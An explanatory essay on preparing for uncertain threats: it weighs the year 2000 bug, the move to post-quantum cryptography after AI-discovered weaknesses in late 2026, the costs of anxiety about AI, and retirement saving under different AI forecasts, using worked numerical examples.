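Defenders of the spending can fairly reply that much of the world used the same operating systems, databases and banking software, so when an American supplier repaired its product, customers in Italy got the repair too. Countries that started late could also copy methods and tools earlier starters had paid to develop. And Russia had fewer computers running essential services, so it had less to fix.

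### Why success and needless effort look alike

The lack of serious computer failures on 1 January 2000 doesn't show whether the year 2000 repairs were necessary, because it would be expected both if the repairs worked and if the threat had been exaggerated. Comparing organisations that prepared with those that didn't should help, but the comparison is unreliable because repairs to shared software also protected organisations that hadn't prepared.

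| What was true | Losses among those who prepared | Losses among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The bug was serious and each organisation's repairs protected only itself | Small | Large |
| The bug was serious but suppliers' repairs protected nearly everyone | Small | Small |
| The bug was minor and most repairs were needless | Small | Small |

The evidence from Italy and the small businesses counts strongly against the first row but can't distinguish the second from the third. Both of those may be partly true, since the date change involved systems as different as a bank's payment system and an office fax machine.

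The value of preparation therefore has to be judged separately for each system. Suppose the agency had faced the same bug. Repairing its pension payments would cost £1 million, and a failure would cost £20 million, so the repair is worth making if the chance of failure is above 5%. Repairing the system that books staff holidays would cost £50,000, and a failure would cost £20,000, so the agency should wait and fix it in January, even if it is certain to fail. Much of the waste in the late 1990s probably came from repairing systems like the second one in advance.

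Organisations can also collect better evidence while they prepare. Engineers can record each fault they find and what it would have done if left alone. They can leave a few unimportant systems unrepaired and see what happens. The agency's one-day payment drill would serve the same purpose. Most of that evidence is gone once the date has passed, and people then tend to choose the explanation that suits them, such as that the repairs they paid for worked or that the repairs they mocked were never needed.

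Part of the spending was useful whichever reading is right, so it would pass the low-regret test. Many organisations listed all their computer systems for the first time, replaced old ones that would soon have needed replacing anyway, and wrote plans for working without computers.

### Quantum codebreaking and Mosca's rule

Quantum codebreaking poses the opposite problem to the year 2000 bug. Experts know fairly well what a large quantum computer would do to encryption, but not when anyone will have one.

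When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key, a step called key establishment. The bank also proves its identity with a digital signature. Both steps usually rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which are safe only while nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do so. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but uses problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST, the US standards agency, published its main post-quantum standards in 2024: ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures.

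An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, so switching to quantum-resistant encryption shortly before such a machine arrives would be too late to protect that data. The law firm Skadden (2026) gives intelligence sources, health records and trade secrets as examples of data already at risk.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change the systems, and z the number of years until a codebreaking machine exists. There is a problem if

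x + y > z

If data must stay secret for 10 years and switching to new encryption takes 8, the last data sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year 18. A quantum computer that can break the old encryption could expose that data if it arrives before then.

Suppose the machine arrives in year 12. Even though the agency finished changing its systems four years earlier, anything it sent between years 2 and 8 still has to be secret, and an attacker who stored it can now read it. Six years of data are exposed, which is 18 minus 12. Each year the agency cuts from the change removes one year of exposed data, but the agency cannot protect data that an attacker has already copied.

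Mosca's rule requires a single value for z, but forecasters can offer only a range. For example, if the hazard rate is constant and the median is 15 years (an invented figure), the machine has a 56% chance of arriving within 18 years. The rule also doesn't show how much to spend. A council that sends meeting agendas and a ministry that sends the names of informants may have the same y and z, but only the ministry would suffer a large loss if its messages were decrypted.

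Signatures are different, because an attacker can't use a future machine to forge a signature on a payment made today. For most signatures x is close to zero, so the migration only has to finish before the machine exists. The exceptions are signatures checked by devices that will trust the same signing key for decades, such as satellites and some industrial equipment.

### Cheap steps and full migration

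An organisation can begin preparing without deciding when to replace all its encryption. It can list where it uses encryption, which systems hold data that must stay secret for a long time, and which equipment nobody can update. It can also design its software so that staff can replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the system, a property called cryptographic agility.

Both steps nearly pass the low-regret test. The list is useful whenever anyone finds a flaw in an encryption product, with or without quantum computers. Replaceable encryption costs more at the start but makes each later change cheaper. Full migration costs more and is harder to justify in every scenario, because it may mean buying new hardware, renegotiating contracts and risking outages. If no codebreaking machine or other attack ever appeared, much of that money would be wasted.

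US policy now requires both. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gave each federal agency 30 days to name someone to lead the change, whose duties include keeping an inventory of the agency's encryption. It also orders guidance on a machine-readable list of the encryption inside each product. The fixed dates are:

| Systems | Change | Date |
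|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Federal high-value and high-impact systems | Key establishment | By 31 December 2030 |
| The same systems | Digital signatures | By 31 December 2031 |
| Federal contractors covered by a planned rule | NIST's standards, including post-quantum ones | By 31 December 2030 |

The purchasing rule comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) explains. The other dates come from the order, which gives regulators until 19 December 2026 to propose the rule for contractors.

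News reports give different deadlines for the rest of the government. Otto writes that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, write that agencies have until 2035 to finish. The order sets no completion date for systems outside the high-value and high-impact groups.

The earlier date for key establishment makes sense under Mosca's rule, since stored data are at risk now and most signatures are not. But even a department that finishes in December 2030 will have a problem if the data it sends before then must stay secret for ten years and a codebreaking machine exists before the end of 2040.

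### The news of late 2026

Two separate discoveries changed this picture within a week, and many people confused them.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for attacking problems based on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in one. Structured lattices have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the encryption faster, and the new algorithm exploits it. The discovery therefore concerned the replacement encryption, not the encryption that most organisations are trying to replace.

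A panel of cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack poses no practical danger to the standards at present. Against even their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks would need vastly fewer, and even those are impractical. The result matters because it shows that if designers enlarged the structured parts of the lattice, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by using more parts of a fixed size, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly.

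The panel expects the attack to improve soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever reach the real standards. It still advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, since a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far less effort. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to speed up their planned transitions aggressively, starting with the most critical systems.

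The other discovery concerns encryption in use today. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some of this encryption. They said the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but called on industry to upgrade quickly. Eight large technology companies supported the call that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

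Officials did not name the affected methods, so outsiders had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) notes that the NSA told operators to look for certain elliptic curves but accepted a larger curve and RSA as stopgaps. He infers that the 256-bit curves protecting much of the internet are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack doesn't need a quantum computer. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred the same stopgaps. He adds that both readings call for a faster move and for encryption that people can change again, so nobody has to settle the question before acting.

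*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics of some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to finish their own migration, previously several years away, in the first half of 2027. They are not publishing their methods, so the public still can't tell how close the weaknesses are to a usable attack.

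In Mosca's rule, z therefore becomes the wait for whichever attack comes first, quantum or conventional. Suppose the quantum machine still has a median of 15 years, and a practical attack with ordinary computers has a hazard rate of 0.05 a year. Adding the two rates cuts the median wait to about 7 years and raises the chance of a practical attack within 18 years from 56% to 82%. The 0.05 is invented, but any added risk would shorten the wait. Organisations that had planned around the slow progress of quantum hardware were watching the wrong indicator.

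### How fast to move

Moving faster has its own risks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a repeat of the year 2000 upgrade without the years of planning and testing. He argues that a rushed change would cost more and could take down important systems. The Pentagon's satellite failure, caused by a repair, is a small example of this risk. He also quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who considers the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

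Organisations can heed both these warnings and the officials' call for speed if they divide the work, which the planners of 1976 did not do. The agency can switch its internet connections to post-quantum key establishment first, because widely used software already supports it and every month of delay adds to the data that attackers can store. Changing signatures takes longer, because a system remains open to forgery until it stops trusting every old key. The agency can test those changes on one office before extending them to the rest. Otto reports similar advice from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but advised a measured approach for most others.

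### When the new standards may weaken too

If the agency built all its systems around ML-KEM and someone broke it five years later, the migration would be an expensive mistake. Such a break is unlikely on present evidence, but post-quantum methods have failed before. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of expert review, with an attack that took about an hour on one processor core.

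AI produced another example in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature method that had passed two rounds of review and that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, according to CyberScoop, so its users would have needed keys twice as long. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, though they had known about the attack for weeks, according to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter.

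The weaknesses found in SIKE and HAWK don't show that a finished standard is equally fragile, because both were candidates and the purpose of a review is to find such weaknesses. But Anthropic says its November results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and AI now finds attacks faster than committees can approve replacements.

The agency can work out when replaceable encryption is worth the extra cost. Suppose a fixed design costs £10 million, and replacing it would cost another £10 million and take eight years. A replaceable design costs £12 million, but a later change would cost only £2 million and take one year. The extra £2 million is worth paying if the chance of having to change again is above 25%. If each additional year on weakened encryption would also cost the agency £1 million, the threshold falls to 13%, because the replaceable design saves seven such years.

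CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If one method has a 20% chance of failing and the other a 5% chance, the hybrid has a 1% chance, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since the same AI models can search for weaknesses in both. The most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda distrusts. If he is right, the hybrid still offers the full protection of ML-KEM, but the curve adds little. The panel therefore wants NIST to standardise methods based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are slower.

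Software that accepts several encryption methods is more complicated, and an attacker may be able to trick it into using the weakest one, so staff have to switch off old methods as well as add new ones. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) calls the ability to change methods an important part of the move to quantum-resistant encryption, but some equipment will never have it. A smart meter or a satellite may keep its original encryption for twenty years. Before buying such equipment, the agency should ask the supplier how it would change the encryption and how long that would take.

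## Counting the cost of anxiety

So far the agency has weighed the cost of preparing against the losses a disruption would cause. People also suffer while they wait to find out. Anticipatory anxiety is distress felt now about a possible future event. A clerk who lies awake because AI may take her job loses that sleep whether AI arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never.

The agency weights the loss from a disruption by the probability that the disruption will happen. Distress counts in full, like the price of a preparation, because people suffer it in every scenario. Distress also builds up over time, so a late arrival, which would give the agency years to replace its software, could be the worst scenario for someone who worries throughout.

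Preparation can increase anxiety or reduce it. A box of food and torches may help a household stop thinking about power cuts, which is a benefit even in years without one. A badly written warning can frighten people who were not worried before, and they suffer from that fear even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

### Feelings as part of the outcome

Economists usually value a choice by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends this approach to include what people feel before they learn the outcome. In a simple two-period version, a person doesn't know in the first period what will happen, and their feelings depend on what they expect. In the second period they find out. The person chooses whatever gives the best total over both periods, including those feelings.

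For a threat with probability p and loss L, the expected cost becomes

a(p) + p × L

where a(p) is the distress of living with the belief that the threat has probability p.

This term changes the value of information. Earlier, the agency had no reason to pay for a study that couldn't change its decision. Now that the calculation includes feelings, such a study can be worth buying or avoiding.

Suppose a worker believes there is a 20% chance that her employer will close her department next year, and she can do nothing about it. That belief causes her 1 unit of distress. She would suffer 10 units if she knew the closure was coming and none if she knew it wasn't. If her manager offers to tell her, accepting would give her an average of 2 units of distress, so she is better off not knowing. A colleague who finds uncertainty harder to bear might suffer 4 units from the same 20% chance, and 10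 if he knew the closure was coming. Finding out would halve his expected distress, even though he couldn't act on the answer.

The first worker's choice changes if she can use the information. If an early warning would let her find another job and save 8 units, asking brings an expected gain of 1.6 units and adds only 1 unit of distress. Avoiding news is therefore easiest to justify when the news wouldn't change what the person does.

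Caplin and Leahy also show that anticipatory feelings can lead people to make plans they later reverse. Suppose a man is considering a retraining course next year. It would cost him 5 and reduce his expected losses by 4, so it isn't worth taking for its practical benefits alone. But knowing that he will take it would spare him 3 units of worry this year. The total benefit is 7, so he plans to enrol. By the time he has to pay, he has already had the year of calm, so he compares only the cost of 5 with the remaining benefit of 4, and cancels.

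If he can foresee that he will cancel, the plan won't calm him. He could solve this by paying 2 of the 5 in advance, with no refund. The rest of the course would then cost 3 and still be worth 4, so he would go.

The model shows how feelings can affect a decision, but it doesn't measure how strong those feelings are. Caplin and Leahy's example concerns investors, whose feelings while they wait can affect asset prices. To apply the model to AI, we would need to know how distress changes with the probability and timing of a threat.

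### Experiments with unpredictable shocks

Psychologists have studied this with electric shocks, which they can control precisely. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 healthy adults played a guessing game. On each of 320 trials, they saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. If there was a snake, they always received a painful shock to the hand. The odds of a snake under each rock changed without notice every 26 to 38 trials and ranged from 90:10 to 50:50. A correct guess earned five pence but didn't prevent the shock.

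The researchers used each participant's guesses to estimate their beliefs about the odds. Participants reported the most stress when they thought a snake and no snake were equally likely. Their pupils also widened and their skin conducted electricity better, both signs of bodily arousal.

The experiment's stress ratings are better evidence about unpredictability than about the chance of harm. Whenever a snake became more likely under one rock, it became less likely under the other. If the two rocks appeared equally often, participants could expect a shock on about half the trials throughout, but their ability to predict which trials would bring one changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 50% chance of disaster is more distressing than a 90% chance.

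Uncertain timing also adds to distress. In an experiment described in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, people knew that each threatening trial would end with a shock, an unpleasant photograph and a sound such as a scream. In some trials a countdown showed them when, while in others the numbers appeared in random order and the wait could last from about 9 to 30 seconds. The average wait was the same, but people reported more fear and anxiety when they couldn't tell how long the wait would be.

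*Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* (Holley, Varga and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this effect to the hazard rate. If a shock is equally likely to come at any of four moments, the chance that it comes at the first is 25%. As long as it hasn't come, the chance rises to 33% at the second moment, 50% at the third and 100% at the last.

In a test of this idea, 42 people received 50 unavoidable shocks in each of two settings. The shocks tended to come early in a 30-second trial in one setting and late in the other. At the start of a trial, the chance of a shock during the middle 20 seconds was the same in both settings. But more of the early-setting trials had ended by then, so the hazard rate was higher in the early-setting trials still running.

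Participants then earned one cent a second until they received a shock or chose to leave. They left the early setting sooner and found it more frightening. Of the 21 people who had to say which setting made them more anxious, 19 chose the early one.

Participants left the early setting more often, even at times when they estimated that a shock was less likely there. Holley and colleagues see this as a sign that fear can be maladaptive. But someone deciding whether to stay another second should go by the hazard rate, which is the chance of a shock in that second given that none has come yet. By that measure, the participants' decisions to leave may have been sounder than their estimates.

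In this experiment, a shock had to come within 30 seconds, so the hazard rate rose as time ran out, and fear rose with it. Transformative AI has no such deadline. If fear of AI also follows the hazard rate, it could fade in uneventful years and return with news of faster progress.

These experiments support the idea that unpredictable harm is more distressing than the same harm on a known schedule, but they don't show how distressing a threat decades away will be. De Berker and colleagues' participants were 19 to 35 years old, had helped to set the strength of the shocks and knew the session would soon end. Nobody stays braced for a shock for twelve years; people forget about AI for weeks, get used to the idea, or start worrying about it again in the middle of the night. De Berker and colleagues warn that long-term stress may not behave like the short-term stress they measured.

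### Putting a size on the distress

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the harm done by different illnesses, provides a rough measure of severe distress. It gives each condition a disability weight from 0, for no loss of function, to 1, for a state equivalent to death. The weights come from surveys in which 60,890 people read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. Multiplying a condition's weight by the years someone has it gives the number of healthy years they lose.

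*Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease* (Burstein, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) used surveys from the United States and Australia to estimate how many people with an anxiety disorder are at each level of severity.

| Severity | Disability weight | Share of people with an anxiety disorder | Healthy years lost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms at the time | 0 | 28.3% | 0 |
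| Mild | 0.030 | 40.9% | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 0.133 | 18.5% | 0.27 |
| Severe | 0.523 | 12.3% | 1.05 |

A person with moderate anxiety loses about a quarter of a healthy year over two years. If the condition lasted for the 12 years to a median arrival date, they would lose 1.6 healthy years, even if the technology then did them no harm.

The average weight across all four groups is about 0.10, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the severe group, who make up an eighth of the patients. If distress about AI follows a similar pattern, helping the few people who become seriously ill would do more good than slightly reassuring everyone. The shares are approximate, however. *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* describes a newer method that corrects some limitations of the one used to produce these figures.

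These weights describe disorders, not ordinary worry. Someone who sleeps badly after reading an alarming forecast doesn't have a mild anxiety disorder, so it would be wrong to multiply 0.03 by the number of people who tell pollsters that AI worries them. Burstein and colleagues stress that the weights measure loss of function, not loss of welfare. Someone who goes to work every day feeling wretched may therefore lose more welfare than the weights capture.

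Even with these limits, the numbers can show when distress might change a decision. Suppose the agency's core programme begins with a letter telling 100,000 pensioners that AI could interrupt their payments. If 1% of them developed a mild anxiety disorder lasting a year, they would lose 30 healthy years in total. At £50,000 per healthy year, this would add £1.5 million to the programme's £4 million cost. With a 20% chance of disruption, the expected total cost with the programme would then be £19.5 million, just below the £20 million for doing nothing. If 2% became ill, doing nothing would be cheaper.

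Both percentages are invented, and a letter might well have no such effect. But the agency can keep offline records and train its staff without frightening anyone. If it has to write to pensioners, it can tell them what to do about a late payment.

### What researchers know about AI anxiety

Psychiatrists have only begun to study distress about AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the research, treats this anxiety as a response to stress that can make existing problems worse, and concludes that it is not a separate diagnosis. It can include fear of falling behind at work or losing a job, distrust of automated decisions, unease about machines that seem human, and dread of a catastrophe.

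The evidence on causes is weak. Most of the studies Jo found surveyed people only once and relied on self-reports. In one of them, covering 217 Romanian adults, stress related to AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. The stress may have made people anxious, but anxious people may also find new technology more stressful. The study used a general measure of stress about technology, so the 12% may not be specific to AI.

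We know little about how common serious distress is. Jo cites a large study in which women reported more anxiety about AI than men, and people over 60 reported particularly high levels. But most research has covered students, workers and users of technology, and she calls for studies of whole populations. A useful survey would use a random sample and a tested scale, include questions about whether the worry disrupts sleep or work, and be repeated later with the same people.

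Weaker surveys can be misleading. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in 2023 for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* and reported that 96% had a fear of death related to AI and 92.7% were anxious that life might be meaningless. There are good reasons to doubt these figures, which would otherwise suggest a mental health emergency.

The researchers recruited volunteers through social media. They used a general questionnaire about existential anxiety and added a few words about recent AI development before each statement. Nobody answered the questionnaire without those words, so we can't tell how many people would have given the same answers anyway. Nearly half the participants (47.7%) had never heard of recent AI such as ChatGPT. Only 45% agreed at least partly that AI might soon replace them at work.

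The scoring seems to have raised the totals as well. Each fear had at least two statements, and the reported percentages are what we would expect if one anxious answer was enough to count a participant as having that fear. Some participants may also have misread the statements, which were in English. For example, 82.3% answered no to "I know life has meaning". It is hard to believe that so many had lost all sense of meaning, whether because of AI or anything else.

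### Why most worries don't come true

People who worry a lot often overestimate how likely bad events are. LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, studied 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition in which people worry excessively about many things and find it hard to stop. Participants recorded their worries for 10 days and tracked what happened over 30 days. Of the predictions that could be tested, 91.4% did not come true, and many participants had none that came true.

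Participants had greatly overestimated how likely their worries were to come true. Those whose worries came true less often also improved more during treatment, which fits the idea that seeing the evidence helped them.

The study is useful for someone whose fear of AI has spread into daily life. If they are sure each week that they will lose their job by the end of it, a written record may show them how often they are wrong. But the study provides very little evidence about rare catastrophes. If transformative AI has a 12-year median and a constant hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in any 30-day period is about 0.5%. Even if that forecast were right, someone who worried about it for a month would find that nothing happened 99.5% of the time. Over five years, the same forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival.

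Counting false alarms also leaves out how bad the real ones are. Most people who worry about a house fire never have one, but they are still right to buy insurance. Experts who thought a flu pandemic was possible in 1976 weren't foolish just because it never came. Someone who worries about every Friday can improve their forecast for the next one by looking at how many past Fridays were harmless, but forecasts about AI need evidence from AI itself.

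### When worry leads to action

Some of the harm anxiety does might be justified if it made people prepare, and research on environmental worry gives this idea some support. *My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not* surveyed 132 people, 39% of whom said they worried about the environment "often" or "all the time". Habitual worriers reported more environmentally friendly behaviour. Their worry was almost unrelated to the kind that doctors treat, so people can evidently worry about a global threat without being ill. But the survey can't show that worry caused the behaviour, since people who care about nature are likely to do more of both.

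Fear of nuclear war seems to have moved fewer people to act. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research in 1987 and found that most Americans seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. People who campaigned against it tended to believe that their political efforts could make a difference. So most inactive people rarely thought about the subject or saw nothing useful to do, rather than being too afraid to act, as campaigners sometimes assume.

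Research on frightening messages, mostly about health, also suggests that fear works best when people know what to do. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that such messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they explained that the recommended action would help, and when people had to take that action only once. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired. This is evidence against the common claim that fear paralyses people, although a leaflet about smoking causes much less fear than months of reading about human extinction.

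Some evidence does suggest that anxiety can paralyse people. *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance* reports an experiment in which participants played a computer game while facing occasional shocks that they couldn't prevent. The threat made them better at avoiding harm by holding back, but not at avoiding it by acting. Holding back is useful when the danger is a snake, but less so when someone needs to update a CV or replace old encryption.

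The amount of worry may matter too. Inverse, an online magazine, reports that women who worry moderately are more likely to have cancer screening than those who worry very little or a great deal. In De Berker and colleagues' guessing game, participants whose stress rose and fell with the uncertainty made better predictions, but their average level of stress made no difference. This suggests that worry is most useful when it responds to evidence, and that staying worried when there is no new evidence helps little.

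A frightening message about AI is therefore more likely to help if it comes with a specific action the audience can take, as the government's advice to store water and a torch does. Telling a 19-year-old that civilisation may end before graduation gives them no such action.

### Ways to reduce distress

The most promising methods reduce distress without making people less prepared. Few have been tested on anxiety about AI, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of worry.

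A person can decide how much to save or which course to take, write down the reasons, and set a date to review the decision instead of reopening it every night. The case for this rests more on reasoning than on trials. With a 12-year median, the chance of arrival in any three months is about 1.4%, so someone who reviews a long-term plan twice a year will rarely lose much by hearing news late. Someone who accepts the November 2026 forecasts should review more often, perhaps every two or three months. They can also choose an event that would prompt an earlier review, and ask a friend to tell them if it happens.

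**Limiting news.** Jo notes that anxious people may search for AI news to reassure themselves and end up more frightened. She suggests choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, and not searching before bed or when anxiety is high. This is clinical advice, and there are still few studies of treatments for AI anxiety. But it fits Caplin and Leahy's model, because the tenth article of the day is unlikely to change anyone's plans but can still make them more anxious.

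Therapists sometimes ask clients to write down exactly what they fear will happen. According to *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, clients later record whether the result was better or worse than expected and how well they coped. The exercise requires a worry specific enough to check, such as "My manager will cut my hours by March" rather than "AI will ruin everything."

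Jo recommends keeping up human relationships, since isolation raises the risk of depression and support from others can reduce the effects of stress. Jo also warns that some vulnerable people may replace human support with chatbots and become more isolated. Climate research suggests that acting with others may help too. In a 2022 study of 284 American students, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that climate anxiety was less strongly linked to depression among those who took part in collective action. The link was no weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling. But the students answered only one survey, so those who were less depressed may simply have had more energy for campaigning.

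**Seeking treatment when daily life suffers.** Signs that worry has become a medical problem include lasting loss of sleep, trouble working or studying, and withdrawal from other people. Anyone with suicidal thoughts needs help immediately. Evidence for treatment is much better here, at least for anxiety in general. *Psychological interventions for generalized anxiety disorder* (Krzikalla, Morina and colleagues, 2023) cites numerous randomised trials showing that cognitive behavioural therapy works for generalised anxiety disorder. This therapy helps people examine and change the thoughts and habits that keep their anxiety going. One version aims to make uncertainty easier to tolerate.

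Therapists have to be careful about what they promise. For a patient who thinks AI will completely replace their job, Jo suggests the more balanced thought that AI may automate some tasks but the patient's judgement and ethical responsibility will remain crucial. That thought is a forecast, and the forecast Lifland and colleagues made in November 2026 casts doubt on it. If the patient later lost the job, the reassurance would look false. A safer thought is "I don't know whether I'll keep this job, and I've decided what to do if I lose it", because it is true under every forecast.

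Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Jo also describes, avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to decide when AI will arrive. Patients learn to notice a frightening thought without treating it as a fact, and to keep doing what matters to them while they are still anxious.

Employers can remove some of the uncertainty. When AI threatens people's work, Jo recommends retraining, changes to their jobs and better communication from managers. The agency may not know whether it will need its payment clerks in 2030, but it can tell them that it will make no decision before June and will give a year's notice of any job losses. The clerks would still have reason to worry, but less often.

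### Whether calm becomes denial

People who take AI risk seriously may object that much of this advice teaches people to ignore the risk. Toby Ord's mayor, who ignores the volcano, probably feels little anxiety about it. Similarly, a person who reads less news, talks to friends and feels better may also stop preparing. If enough voters did the same, governments would feel less pressure to act.

Caplin and Leahy's model helps explain the danger of avoiding information to feel better. The relief comes today, while the harm comes later and only in some scenarios. Someone who feels better after ignoring one warning has a reason to ignore the next. People can also make bad decisions whether they are frightened or calm. One person may stop saving for retirement because they are terrified of AI, and another may stay calm by refusing to think about retraining because the subject upsets them.

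Distress is a poor measure of how seriously someone takes a risk. A firefighter who is calm on the way to a fire isn't denying that it exists, and the agency's payments will be no safer if its director can't sleep. A better measure is whether a person's probabilities and plans still respond to evidence. Lowering an estimate of the danger because the lower figure feels better is denial. Someone who keeps the estimate and makes the preparations it justifies can then go for a walk without denying the risk.

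A review date can help people tell calm from avoidance. A clerk who used to lie awake worrying might decide in December to save £50 a month, take an evening course and look at the forecasts again in March. If she does all this and sleeps well in between, her calm has done her no harm. But if she puts off the March review because she would rather not know, she has started losing time she may need to prepare.

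## Personal choices about saving, study and work

The clerk who has set a review date in March still has to decide how much to save and whether an evening course is enough. She can use the agency's method and weigh both choices scenario by scenario. The calculations illustrate that method and are not financial advice, since they leave out a real person's taxes, debts and family.

### Two opposite reasons not to save

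Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He still has his retirement account from Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Asked on a podcast whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said it looked that way to him.

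In January 2026, Elon Musk said on a podcast that people shouldn't worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away because "it won't matter". He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

Soares and Musk each plan for a single scenario. Soares's own estimate gives humanity up to a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years, and he says he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. Musk admits to being more optimistic than most people. He is also the richest man in the world, so he will be comfortable in old age even if he is wrong. By contrast, fewer than half of the Americans in a Federal Reserve survey said their savings could cover a $2,000 expense.

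Advisor Perspectives (2026) published a reply to Musk suggesting that AI may turn out to be like railroads or electricity. Those inventions transformed work, but growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, and people still had to save for old age. Musk left out this scenario, and it deserves consideration, but planning only for it would also be a mistake.

By the time someone retires, there are roughly four possible outcomes:

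1. AI has not transformed the economy, and retirement works much as it does now.
2. AI has transformed the economy, but people still need money.
3. AI has made so much so cheaply that private savings hardly matter.
4. Humanity is extinct.

Savings are useful in the first two outcomes and nearly useless in the others. They may be more useful than usual in the second, because a person whose wages fall has to live on savings for longer.

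### How much to save

Let s be the chance that savings will matter, which is the chance of either of the first two outcomes. Suppose a worker earns 100 over her working life, has no pension besides her savings, and her retirement will last as long as her working life. We ignore interest for now and assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, so going from 20 to 40 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100.

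If she saves x, she spends 100 − x while working and x in retirement. She should choose the x that maximises

ln(100 − x) + s × ln(x)

At the best x, one more pound saved adds as much expected well-being as one more pound spent now. That happens when 1/(100 − x) equals s/x, which gives

x = 100s/(1 + s)

If savings are certain to matter, she saves 50. At a 50% chance she saves 33, so halving the chance cuts her saving by only a third. If she saved 25 instead, she would spend 75 while working and only 25 in retirement, when an extra pound would do three times as much good. When the chance is already low, halving it cuts her saving by closer to half. For example, she saves 17 at a 20% chance and 9 at a 10% chance.

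People who worry about AI also use a simpler rule. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. This is a quick heuristic from an unpolished draft, and he says his initial calculations pointed to saving somewhat more.

| Chance that savings matter | Formula | Saving in proportion to the chance | Formula with a pension of 20 |
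|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 50% | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| 20% | 17 | 10 | 0 |

The bigger difference between the two methods is which probability they use. Denkenberger's percentage covers only the chance of retiring before the transformation, although he acknowledges that some savings would be useful afterward if governments paid people too little to live on. A 35-year-old who plans to retire at 65 and accepts a 12-year median with a constant hazard rate has an 18% chance of retiring before transformative AI arrives, so she would save 9 under the rule. If she thinks money would still matter in half of the transformed futures, s is 59% and she would save 37 under the formula.

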